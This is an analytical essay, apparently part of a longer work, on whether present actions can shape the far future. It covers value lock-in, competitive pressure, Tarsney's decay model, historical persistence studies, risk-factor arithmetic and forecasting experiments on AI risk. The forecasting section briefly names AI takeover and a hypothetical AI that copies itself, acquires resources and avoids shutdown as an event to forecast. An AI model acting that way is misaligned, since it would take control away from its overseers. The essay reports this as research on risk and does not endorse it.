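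In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a government that dominates the world might use AGI to make its constitution last forever. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and make every military and police machine obey it too. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that their aims hadn't drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

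That comparison also shows that even if an AGI's goals persisted, their effects would be hard to predict. Less than four years after Madison and Hamilton had helped to write the Constitution, they disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. A single AGI would at least give one answer, but it might apply old goals to a new situation in a way that its makers would have hated. MacAskill needs both persistence and predictability, because he is looking for effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good we should expect the distant future to be.

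People also disagree about what "lock-in" means. According to *What is lock-in?*, Riedel proposed in 2021 that values are locked in if there is an AGI singleton (a single highest-level decision-maker) whose values never change. A looser definition, which he later wrote with Finnveden and Shulman, counts a feature of the world as locked in once uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen sharply. A society can be locked in by this definition and still keep changing. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, its government might later change a great deal, but which country dominated could still affect the value of the far future.

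Forethought describes several other ways in which today's values or distribution of power might last:

- **Rulers who don't die.** Stalin, if he could have copied his mind, might have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself.
- **Successors made to order.** New generations have always differed from their parents. If people can choose the preferences of the minds they create, a dictator won't need surveillance, because nobody will want to rebel. A democracy could make the same mistake by designing children who share all its moral views, since moral progress may depend on new people seeing things afresh.
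- **Changing one's own mind for good.** A religious zealot might choose to become unable to doubt, or to want to obey a particular teacher and to go on wanting it.
- **An end to invention.** New technology has often upset the powerful. Once people have discovered nearly everything they can, that source of upheaval disappears.
- **Strong defence.** If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first can keep them. A fair auction could still make today's richest groups permanently powerful.

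Space settlement could start early. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

Rulers can achieve permanence in steps. In Forethought's example, a dictator who secures ten years in power and uses them to secure another twenty has reached what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how the danger to the regime changes over time. A regime with a 10% chance of falling in every decade has practically no chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the first period of security lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the chance of falling is 10% per period, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to just over 10,000 years. It would still fall eventually.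 But if the chance of falling also halves with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

MacAskill expects people to try to make their values permanent, because they always have. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot all purged their opponents. These examples support the claim that people will try, but they are weak evidence that the results will last, since Hitler's regime lasted twelve years and Pol Pot's less than four. The argument for permanence therefore depends on new technology removing nearly everything that brought earlier regimes down.

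Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he counts this possibility, called lock-in, among the weakest points of his argument and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". Robin Hanson had already criticised this part of the argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias. MacAskill is also uncertain, but he guesses that about a third of the variance in the future's value (a measure of how widely the possible values are spread) will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

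### When competition decides

Competition might also prevent people from making their influence last. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that evolution has no general tendency to preserve what people value. Play, art and perhaps even consciousness may have survived so far because they were useful. If they stop being useful, groups that give them up could replace groups that don't. Bostrom concludes that in some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits succeed.

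Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming may be an example. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they outnumbered hunter-gatherers when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, a change that nobody chose for humanity and that nobody at the time could have stopped.

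The same thing could happen to digital minds that compete for work. Employers might copy the most focused and committed ones until the minds running the economy had quite different goals from the people who built the first ones. Hanson has described a similar process in space, where settlers who use resources only for further settlement gradually outcompete the rest.

Even a small disadvantage in growth can eventually reduce a group to a tiny share of the total. Suppose that 99.9% of settlers spend a tenth of their resources on things they enjoy and grow by 0.9% a year, while the other 0.1% spend everything on expansion and grow by 1%. The two groups are equal in size after about 6,900 years, and after 13,800 years the second group makes up 99.9% of the total. The first group could avoid this by expanding at full speed and postponing its pleasures until there was nowhere left to expand. Competition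 therefore destroys what people value only if it rewards them for *losing* the wish to enjoy anything, not just for waiting. It could do that if patient groups tend to forget what they were waiting for.

Modern life seems to count against the view that competition determines what lasts. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, though nuclear power is generally safer and the restriction probably costs them money. Religions and constitutions last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. People today are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can afford some inefficiency, but growth in income per person has to stop eventually, and population could catch up. Technology also changes so fast that no set of habits has time to drive out its rivals before conditions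 change again. If invention slows, selection will have more time to work.

Assadi considers three conditions that could let people choose their future: a world government, strong cooperation between many independent powers, and a defensive advantage so great that each group can ignore its rivals.

If one country's growth sped up enough, it might conquer the others and form a world government. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar jump starting from 15% could leave one country with nearly all of it. But power doesn't depend only on output. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its influence, because it has nuclear weapons.

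Cooperation doesn't always need a government. In the 1970s, fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by dividing the sea into numbered spots, drawing lots for them and moving along one place each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. But they could see each other's boats, and settlers around different stars could not watch each other this way.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, it is at least as likely as their joint absence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that cooperation then fails too, and a 70% chance that defence is then too weak. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 21%. Getting that minimum below 1% would require about 79% confidence in each condition, even if the earlier ones had failed. A condition also has to last. A world government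 that broke up after a million years would have shaped only a small part of the time in which Earth can support life.

The conditions that stop competition are almost the same as Forethought's conditions for lock-in, which also include concentrated global power, AGI-enforced treaties and strong defence. If those conditions arrive, people can choose their future, but they can also fix it too early. Without those conditions, competition may change people's values whatever they choose. Avoiding both problems would take institutions strong enough to restrain competition but still open to correction. Assadi doesn't claim that an evolutionary future would be bad, and farming eventually made modern medicine and universities possible. Somebody who distrusts today's powerful people might prefer an evolutionary future to the one those people would choose.

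### When later events cancel the effect

Tarsney argues in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that people could certainly change the distant future if they knew enough. For example, somebody who knew the true probability of every consequence could write instructions for the world's leaders, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow the instructions. The difficulty is that nobody knows which of today's actions will have lasting effects.

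An improvement makes a lasting difference only if the good state continues and the bad state would have continued without the improvement. Suppose campaigners win a constitutional right. The difference they made would end if a coup abolished the right twenty years later, or if other campaigners would have won it by then anyway.

Tarsney calls both kinds of event "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they arrive at a constant rate $r$. The chance that none has happened by time $t$ is $e^{-rt}$. He then compares two ways to spend a million dollars: on vitamin A supplements, which would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life, and on reducing existential risk. He counts only effects that begin at least a thousand years from now. If people stay on Earth, the expected value of reducing the risk is

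$$EV = p\,v_e \int_0^{t_f} e^{-rt}\, dt$$

where $p$ is the increase in the chance that civilisation exists when the far future begins, $v_e$ is the value of civilisation on Earth per year, and $t_f$ is the time when life becomes impossible. If people settle other stars, it is

$$EV = p \int_0^{t_f} \left[v_e + v_s\, n\big((t-t_l)s\big)\right] e^{-rt}\, dt$$

where $v_s$ is the value per star per year, $t_l$ is when settlement begins, $s$ is its speed, and $n$ is the number of stars within the distance that settlers have reached. They spread in all directions, so within our galaxy $n$ grows with the cube of time.

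Tarsney chooses cautious values for most of these. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked only on improving humanity's chance of survival for a thousand years, they could raise it by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so $p$ is $2 \times 10^{-14}$. He also assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that each star supports 300 million people. The table shows his results for two rates, as multiples of the value of spending the money on vitamin A.

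| Chance of a nullifying event each year | Chance that the effect lasts 10,000 years | Value if people stay on Earth | Value if people settle space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.0012 | 33,200 |

If humanity stays on Earth, dividing the decay rate $r$ by 100 makes the money 100 times as valuable, and vitamin A remains the better choice. If humanity settles space, the same change makes the money nearly 100 million times as valuable. While settlers are filling the galaxy, the value is roughly proportional to the integral of $t^3e^{-rt}$ over time, which is $6/r^4$, so dividing the rate by ten multiplies the value by about 10,000.

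The unfavourable results for Earth depend heavily on the cautious assumptions. Under those assumptions, work on existential risk beats vitamin A only if the rate is below about one in 80 million a year. If a million dollars bought a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk, and the solar system eventually held 100 times as much value as Earth does today, any rate below about 0.6% a year would be enough.

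Nobody knows $r$, and averaging the value of the money over the possible rates favours the long term. Someone who finds the two rates in the table equally likely should value the money at about 16,600 if people will settle space. Using the average of the two rates instead would give only about 0.005. Tarsney finds that a one-in-1,000 chance of settling space, combined with a one-in-1,000 chance that $r$ is then at most one in a million a year, is enough to make reducing existential risk the better choice by a factor of 47. He is uneasy about this result because an enormous decision could depend on a tiny probability.

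### Is extinction a special case?

Tarsney suspects that $r$ is higher for reforming institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later people can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if today's reformers fail. Many people go further and believe that preventing extinction is the only way to predictably affect the distant future.

Forethought doubts that extinction is such a special case. Besides the better-than-even chance that another species would replace us, MacAskill sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nothing on Earth did. If both chances are 50%, our part of the universe has only a one-in-four chance of staying empty. Preventing extinction then does about a quarter as much good as it first appears to, if the replacements would be as good as we would be.

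MacAskill also argues that many people who think only survival has predictable effects are inconsistent, because they want to prevent AI takeover too. An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own. To call that outcome worse, they have to judge one kind of civilisation against another, which they said nobody could do. This is a good argument against refusing to compare any futures at all. It doesn't show that every comparison is equally easy, and someone could reasonably be more confident comparing a human civilisation with an AI one than comparing two rival human governments.

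Tarsney's constant rate also leaves out much of the other two views. A regime that reaches escape velocity faces a rate that keeps falling. Under strong competition, the rate differs from one change to another, because selection removes habits that are a competitive disadvantage and keeps those that are an advantage. Tarsney himself points out that some effects could last without any fixed state lasting. Suppose a society's moral values get better or worse at random, with equal odds. A one-step improvement today would leave every later generation's values one step better on average than they would otherwise have been, even as those values kept changing. Influence is lost only if something pulls society back or resets it.

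### What the past can show

Economists have looked for effects that lasted for centuries. Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) compares places on either side of the old boundary of the mita, a system of forced labour that Spain imposed on parts of Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. Dell found that households inside the boundary now consume about 25% less. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), found that German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death were more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. The link was weaker in cities with a history of long-distance trade, which suggests that contact with outsiders can reduce such attitudes.

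The effects of other shocks fade quickly. Donald Davis and David Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), found that most of the Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War had regained their former rank by size within about fifteen years.

The economist Morgan Kelly thinks much of the evidence for persistence is statistically unreliable. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, soil, religion and wealth, so two unrelated maps can appear to match. Suppose a study covers 100 towns in ten clusters, and the towns in each cluster are almost identical. The study effectively has about ten observations, so its margin of error should be about three times as wide as it would be if the towns were treated as independent. A result that looked overwhelming, at four standard errors from zero, would then be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance.

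In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise that varied smoothly from place to place. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. The number of published findings is therefore a poor guide to how often historical influences last. Economists also have more reason to study an old institution if they already suspect that it had lasting effects. Kelly's result doesn't prove that the effects are unreal, and comparing close neighbours across a boundary, as Dell does, reduces the problem he found.

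Even the genuine cases may not last long enough. If an effect has a 50% chance of surviving for 500 years, its chance of being nullified is about 0.14% a year. That is ten times the rate at which, by Tarsney's estimate, work on existential risk stops being worthwhile, assuming that people settle space. To reach his threshold, an effect would need a 50% chance of lasting about 5,100 years, roughly as long as people have been writing. A reform with larger benefits could fade faster and still be worth the money, but the benefits would have to be much larger to make up for lasting only a few centuries.

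### What would settle it

Researchers can soon test some of the disputed claims. Engineers could find out whether an AI system keeps its goals through years of further learning, and whether an older copy can reliably detect changes in a newer one. Finnveden and colleagues' mechanism is much less plausible if goals drift and the checks miss it, and more plausible if governments that rely on AI for policing and administration lose power far less often than earlier governments did. Economists could also choose a list of historical events before looking at their modern effects, and report how many have no detectable effect today.

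Competition would seem a weaker force if rival states or companies kept to an agreed limit for decades even though breaking it would have been profitable. If each of them gave up practices it valued because a competitor had given them up first, competition would seem stronger.

No such test can measure how quickly influences disappear over thousands of years. To be 95% confident that a yearly rate is below Tarsney's threshold, one would have to watch for about 22,000 years without a failure. Watching 200 institutions for 111 years each would provide equivalent evidence only if they failed independently and the future resembled the past. MacAskill and Assadi both expect AI to change what makes institutions last, so the old failure rates may not apply. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. In Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic forecasts,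 experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events five years ahead but remained significantly better than it.

Proof that present influences last could also come too late to act on. If lock-in is possible, nobody can confirm that a regime is permanent until long after the last opportunity to change it, and MacAskill thinks this opportunity could pass well before the technology for permanent control exists.

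## How factors are identified and weighed

Researchers have to identify factors in advance because nobody can wait thousands of years to learn which ones mattered. One way is to break a route to catastrophe into stages and ask what makes each stage more likely, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do with their three layers of defence. Another is to study historical cases, which can reveal factors nobody had thought to list. For example, Nielsen mentions researchers who accidentally made mousepox far deadlier. Their accident suggests that how well scientists can predict the results of their own experiments is a factor, which no list of dangerous germs would include.

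Historical cases are misleading if researchers look only at disasters. If all ten wars in a study followed arms races, arms races look decisive, but they look much less so if ninety other arms races ended peacefully. Research on existential risk has a further problem that careful study cannot fix, because every case on record comes from a world that survived. Historians can learn what makes a war or an epidemic more likely, but hardly anything about what would make one cause human extinction.

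Researchers can also ask people who disagree what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tried this with the risk from AI. Its results are easier to interpret once we know how to measure a factor's importance when factors cause one another.

### Direct and indirect effects

In a hypothetical century, there is a 50% chance of a great-power war. A war could cause an existential catastrophe through the fighting itself, and it could also make states less willing to cooperate on other dangers. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in each situation.

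| | Cooperation strong | Cooperation weak |
|---|---|---|
| **No war** | 2% | 6% |
| **War** | 5% | 15% |

Cooperation is weak 20% of the time without a war and 70% of the time with one. The risk is therefore 2.8% without a war (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 6%) and 12% with one (0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 15%). War adds 9.2 percentage points in total.

The direct effect is the increase in risk if war broke out but cooperation stayed as it would have been in peacetime. The risk would then be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15%, or 7%, which is 4.2 points above the peacetime level. The indirect effect is the increase in risk if peace held but cooperation were as poor as a war would have made it. The risk would then be 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 6%, or 4.8%, which is 2 points above the peacetime level.

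The two effects add up to 6.2 of the 9.2 points. The other 3 come from an interaction, because war weakens cooperation and is also more dangerous when cooperation is weak. Some analysts would include those 3 points in the indirect effect, because restoring cooperation during a war would lower the risk from 12% to 7%. Analysts could therefore correctly put the indirect effect at either 2 points or 5, so anyone who quotes a figure should explain which comparison it uses.

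Whether war and weak cooperation interact depends on whether the change in risk is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. War adds 3 percentage points to the risk when cooperation is strong and 9 when it is weak, which suggests a large interaction. A researcher using ratios would report no interaction, because war multiplies the risk by 2.5 in both cases. Percentage points matter more for deciding what to do, since they measure how much safer people would be.

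This assumes that war causes the loss of cooperation. An economic depression might instead cause both, and historical records could look the same either way. If a depression is the cause, preventing the war would not improve cooperation, and the risk would fall from 12% to 4.8% rather than 2.8%.

### Counting the same risk twice

Ord measures a risk factor by how far total risk would fall without it. In the invented century, war has a 50% chance, so total risk is halfway between 2.8% and 12%, or 7.4%.

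| What people achieve | Remaining risk | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No war | 2.8% | 4.6 points |
| Cooperation always strong | 3.5% | 3.9 points |
| Both | 2% | 5.4 points |

As with hostility and disease surveillance in the earlier example, adding the separate reductions overstates the joint reduction. The separate reductions sum to 8.5 points, which is more than the total risk. The true joint reduction is 5.4 points, so the sum counts 3.1 points twice. Of these, 2.5 points are risk that arises because war destroys cooperation, which people could remove either by preventing war or by preserving cooperation when war occurs. The other 0.6 points come from centuries in which cooperation would have been weak even without a war, and a war adds to the risk.

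If credit has to be divided between the two factors, the Shapley value from game theory is a fair way to do it. It averages each factor's contribution when people deal with it first and when they deal with it second. Ending war adds 4.6 points if it comes first but only 1.5 if cooperation is already secure, for an average of 3.05. The average for cooperation is 2.35, and the two averages add up to 5.4, the total gain from both.

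This method divides credit well but is a poor guide to action. A funder should ask what the next piece of work would add, given what everyone else is likely to achieve. If others are about to secure cooperation, ending war would add 1.5 points, whatever its fair share of the credit.

### Size, movability and neglect

A large factor can still be a bad one to work on. Funders who want to do as much good as possible therefore often multiply three quantities: how much the risk would fall if people solved the whole problem, how much of the problem more effort would solve, and how much an extra dollar adds to the effort already under way. Continuing with invented numbers:

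| | War | Weak cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk from a complete solution | 4.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Share of the problem solved by doubling the spending | 2% | 1% |
| Present spending | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Fall in risk per extra $100 million | 0.0009 points | 0.02 points |

War is the larger of the two factors, and doubling the spending on addressing it would solve more of the problem than doubling the spending on cooperation. But an extra dollar does about 21 times as much good if it goes to cooperation, because people already spend 50 times as much on addressing war.

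Neglect, the third quantity, is easy to misuse. A field may be small because capable people tried it and gave up, in which case the neglect is a warning rather than an opportunity. It is also easy to count neglect twice, by first estimating that early work in a field is unusually productive and then giving the field extra credit for being small. The safest approach is to estimate directly what the next grant would change and use the three quantities as a check.

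### What an averted disaster reveals

These calculations measure only the chance of survival, but a war that weakens cooperation could also make the future worse even if humanity survives. In MacAskill's terms, the war would then affect both Surviving and Flourishing.

Suppose a surviving future is worth 100 if cooperation is strong and 20 if it is weak. During a war, 1.5 of the 12 percentage points of risk are in worlds where cooperation has held up, and 10.5 are in worlds where it hasn't. A defence that stopped every catastrophe a war would cause would therefore save mostly worlds with weak cooperation, seven in every eight. The saved worlds would be worth 30 on average, whereas the average world at war would be worth 44 if it survived, so the defence would add only 3.6 units of expected value.

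Preventing the war adds about 42 units, because it makes strong cooperation much more likely in worlds that would have survived anyway. Most of that gain would not count under Ord's measure. But the comparison depends on weak cooperation doing permanent damage. If states usually restored cooperation within a generation, the worlds saved during a war would be worth nearly as much as any others.

In general, a measure that removes a fraction $f$ of some risk gains

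$$f \times E[rV] = f \times \left(E[r]\,E[V] + \mathrm{Cov}(r,V)\right)$$

where $r$ is the risk in each possible world and $V$ is that world's value if it survives. The covariance is negative when the worlds in greatest danger are also the ones with the least to offer. For asteroids it should be close to zero, because an asteroid is as likely to hit a kind civilisation as a cruel one.

This is the argument of Trammell's *Which World Gets Saved*, which compares the risk of world war to a "fuse" that would cut off a violent humanity before it could do worse. Trammell raises it as a complication and doesn't claim to know how large the effect is. He also considers work that targets earlier causes of the risk. If campaigners make war less likely by making people more peaceful, the world they save is one with more peaceful people in it. When a reader suggested moral circle expansion as a way to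 improve the future without working on extinction, Trammell replied that it might lower the risk of extinction too, but only by succeeding in its other aims, so it would mostly save good worlds.

Several readers doubted that a disaster reveals much. A war that starts by accident is evidence about warning systems, not human nature. Trammell accepted this, and agreed that there might be little difference between preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids. Another reader argued that people's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances, so even a deliberate war might not show how their descendants would behave a thousand years later. That seems right. The argument from disasters is strongest when their cause will last.

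Considering the worlds in which an intervention matters can still be useful when the value of the future isn't in question. One reader applied this to spending on preventing bioterrorism. If that spending prevents an extinction, someone must have been willing and able to kill everyone. That person, or another like them, might try again with a different weapon. So in the worlds where a narrow defence against germs prevents extinction, a broader defence against would-be mass murderers might have been more valuable.

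### Asking both sides what would change their minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the best direct test of how far people can settle a dispute about existential risk by looking for its cruxes. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants.

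Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptical about the risk from AI. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven participants were concerned about AI, and most had been recommended as AI safety researchers or as generalists who knew the subject well. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median time spent was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 hours for the concerned participants.

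The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than Ord's, covering extinction and unrecoverable collapse but not permanent dystopia. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if it kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years.

| | Concerned group (median) | Sceptics (median) |
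|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, final estimate | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Eight weeks of argument hardly changed participants' estimates. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public beginning to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

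Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the failure. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the other side's best arguments, both groups gave much the same answers as the people who held those views. Participants also used the same form of argument to support opposite conclusions. Sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong for everyone to die, while a concerned participant argued that many would have to go right for everyone to live. Each side could make the other's conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

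Such a result is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects on various subjects. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify, often saying that they now better understood when each side's theory applied.

### How to score a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for quick forecasts and four into questions for more careful ones. For each, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

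To compare the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used a score called the value of information, which measures how far the answer should be expected to move somebody's estimate. Let $p$ be a person's present estimate of the risk, $c$ the chance they give to the event, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ their estimates if it does and doesn't happen. The score is

$$\text{VOI} = c\,D(p_1, p) + (1-c)\,D(p_0, p), \qquad D(q,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

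where $D$ measures the size of a change of mind. It uses logarithms so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than a move from 15% to 18%. The highest possible score belongs to a crystal ball that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen, so it is helpful to give other scores as a percentage of that maximum.

In one example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. This question gets about 2% of the maximum score, which was typical of the best questions for the concerned group.

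A dramatic event can score badly because it is unlikely. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, an event with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening that would raise their estimate to 90% scores about 0.5% of the maximum. An event with an even chance of happening that would move their estimate to 15% or 5%, depending on whether it happens, scores about 4.5%. A researcher who wants to learn something by 2030 should therefore watch for the second event, even though the first would be far more alarming.

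### What the cruxes showed

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A single near-term question was unlikely to close much of the gap, partly because people's present estimate of the risk has to equal the average of their possible future estimates. People who put the risk at 0.1% therefore can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will later put it above 1%. The same rule applies to anyone with a very low estimate.

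Concerned participants would learn most from progress in research on aligning AI, while sceptics would learn most from new technologies that could kill everyone, or from an AI that visibly sought power and did harm. Sceptics didn't trust long theoretical arguments, but many would change their minds if they saw what one predicted happen. Some favourite topics mattered very little. For example, whether AI speeds up American economic growth by 2030 had no value of information for the median member of either group.

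One of the best cruxes was whether other people on one's own side would change their minds. This could be sensible, because respected colleagues who changed their minds would probably have learned something. But it means that part of what looks like two separate bodies of evidence is people responding to their colleagues' opinions.

A declared war between major powers was another strong crux for the concerned group. Their median estimate of the risk was 40% if such a war began by 2030 and about 19% if it didn't. The sceptics' medians were 0.20% and 0.12%, which is also a substantial relative difference but less than a tenth of a percentage point.

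These figures can't replace the invented ones in the earlier example, because most participants were estimating how dangerous a world with a war in it would be, for whatever reason, rather than how much danger the war itself would cause. An event can even reduce risk and still be a sign that risk is higher. Somebody might think that strict regulation of AI reduces the risk and still become more worried on hearing that the United States had passed some, because governments might only do so after a serious scare. A good crux is therefore a good indicator of risk, but working on it may not reduce that risk.

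The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the relation between cruxes as an open question. Participants gave estimates for one event at a time, and nobody knows how they would respond if several surprising events happened together. If many events share a cause, the second and third might add little to the first. But they could also reinforce each other and close far more than 5% of the gap.

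### Closer over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population and very low wellbeing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one such outcome and the sceptics 30%. Sceptics expected most of the same dangers to arrive more slowly. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

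This result changes what the dispute is about. If the danger is centuries away, people have time to build the institutions that von Neumann and Bostrom thought they lacked, but also more time to fail. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Neither starting point is specifically about AI, and benchmark results will not settle which is better.

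The thousand-year figures deserve less weight than the others. Most evidence that good forecasters can predict world events comes from questions that resolve within two years, and several participants stressed how unsure they were. The sample was also tiny, and the researchers chose people because they disagreed, so the figures don't show how common either view is.

### Growing questions from interviews

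The 250 suggestions in the collaboration came mostly from open discussion. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic method from the same institute. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each branching point is an event, labelled with how much that event would raise or lower the chance of the final outcome. In a tree about whether someone is infected with a disease, for example, learning that they have been vaccinated might halve the chance, and learning that they have been near a patient might then multiply it by 3.5.

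The interviewers spent about an hour with each of 21 experts and three superforecasters. They first asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Then they asked for events, usually at three successive dates, that were at least 10% likely at that point and would change the estimate a good deal. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000. A team that included the interviewers then turned these suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to have a definite answer.

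Eight superforecasters then gave estimates for the questions, and McCaslin and colleagues compared how informative 13 of the questions were with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

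That is good evidence that forecasters can find better questions by looking for them. It is weaker evidence about which events matter, because the scores came from eight people who often spent less than a minute on a question. All eight were also fairly sceptical about AI risk, while most of the experts who suggested the events were not. Like the adversarial collaboration, the method doesn't require an event to cause the outcome, so a funder using one of these trees would still have to ask whether changing the event would change anything else.

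The institute has also surveyed experts about the pace of AI progress. In one question, they had to choose between a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for the end of 2030. They couldn't reject all three, so the answers can't show how many expected even less progress than the slow scenario describes.

Even full agreement about the pace of progress might not settle the larger dispute. The groups in the 2023 collaboration agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century, but their estimates of the probability that it would cause a catastrophe by the end of the century differed by a factor of more than 100.

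Asking for a single probability may be a mistake. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than from randomness like that of a dice roll. It gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. A cautious person could put the chance of rolling a star between one in six and four in six. Unlike a median, a range like this would show which factors people know to be important and which they merely can't rule out.

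### Where intuitions about danger come from

When both sides understand the arguments and still disagree, Nielsen thinks the reason is often their professional training. Over thousands of hours, experts acquire intuitions along with facts. Physicists and chemists learn how much power ordinary matter contains, so they find it easy to believe that someone will eventually discover a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple procedure that would do catastrophic damage. He suspects that economists have little intuition for this, just as physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity.

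The adversarial collaboration fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because the two groups differed in many ways besides training, including who their friends were. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that sceptics met more of their deadlines and wrote more emails, and wonders whether personality plays a part. Testing Nielsen's idea would require comparing physicists and economists who were alike in other respects, preferably before they had picked a side.

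Nielsen accepts that nobody should believe in a threat because of the intuitions of one profession. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials would work and why, and what the government should do. Nielsen gives three reasons why nobody can do the same for artificial superintelligence:

- If people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail today, it doesn't take a superhuman mind to find it.
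- A really convincing argument would lead people to prevent the catastrophe, so the prediction would turn out false.
- The most convincing argument would be a detailed plan for killing everyone, which responsible people don't want to write or share.

These are good reasons not to be reassured by the lack of a decisive argument. But they would apply even if there were no danger, so they aren't evidence of it. They also differ in strength. Szilard and Einstein's warning shows that an argument can change what people do without laying out every step. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster has succeeded, even if nobody can prove afterwards that it was right.

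Nielsen thinks recipes for ruin will probably be discovered if science carries on under its present institutions, but says that to argue for this properly he would have to convey an entire scientific culture. A sceptic could reasonably find that frustrating. It may be best to do what the sceptics in the collaboration asked for and turn parts of the theory into predictions that people can check while the stakes are still low.

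### Values inside the definitions

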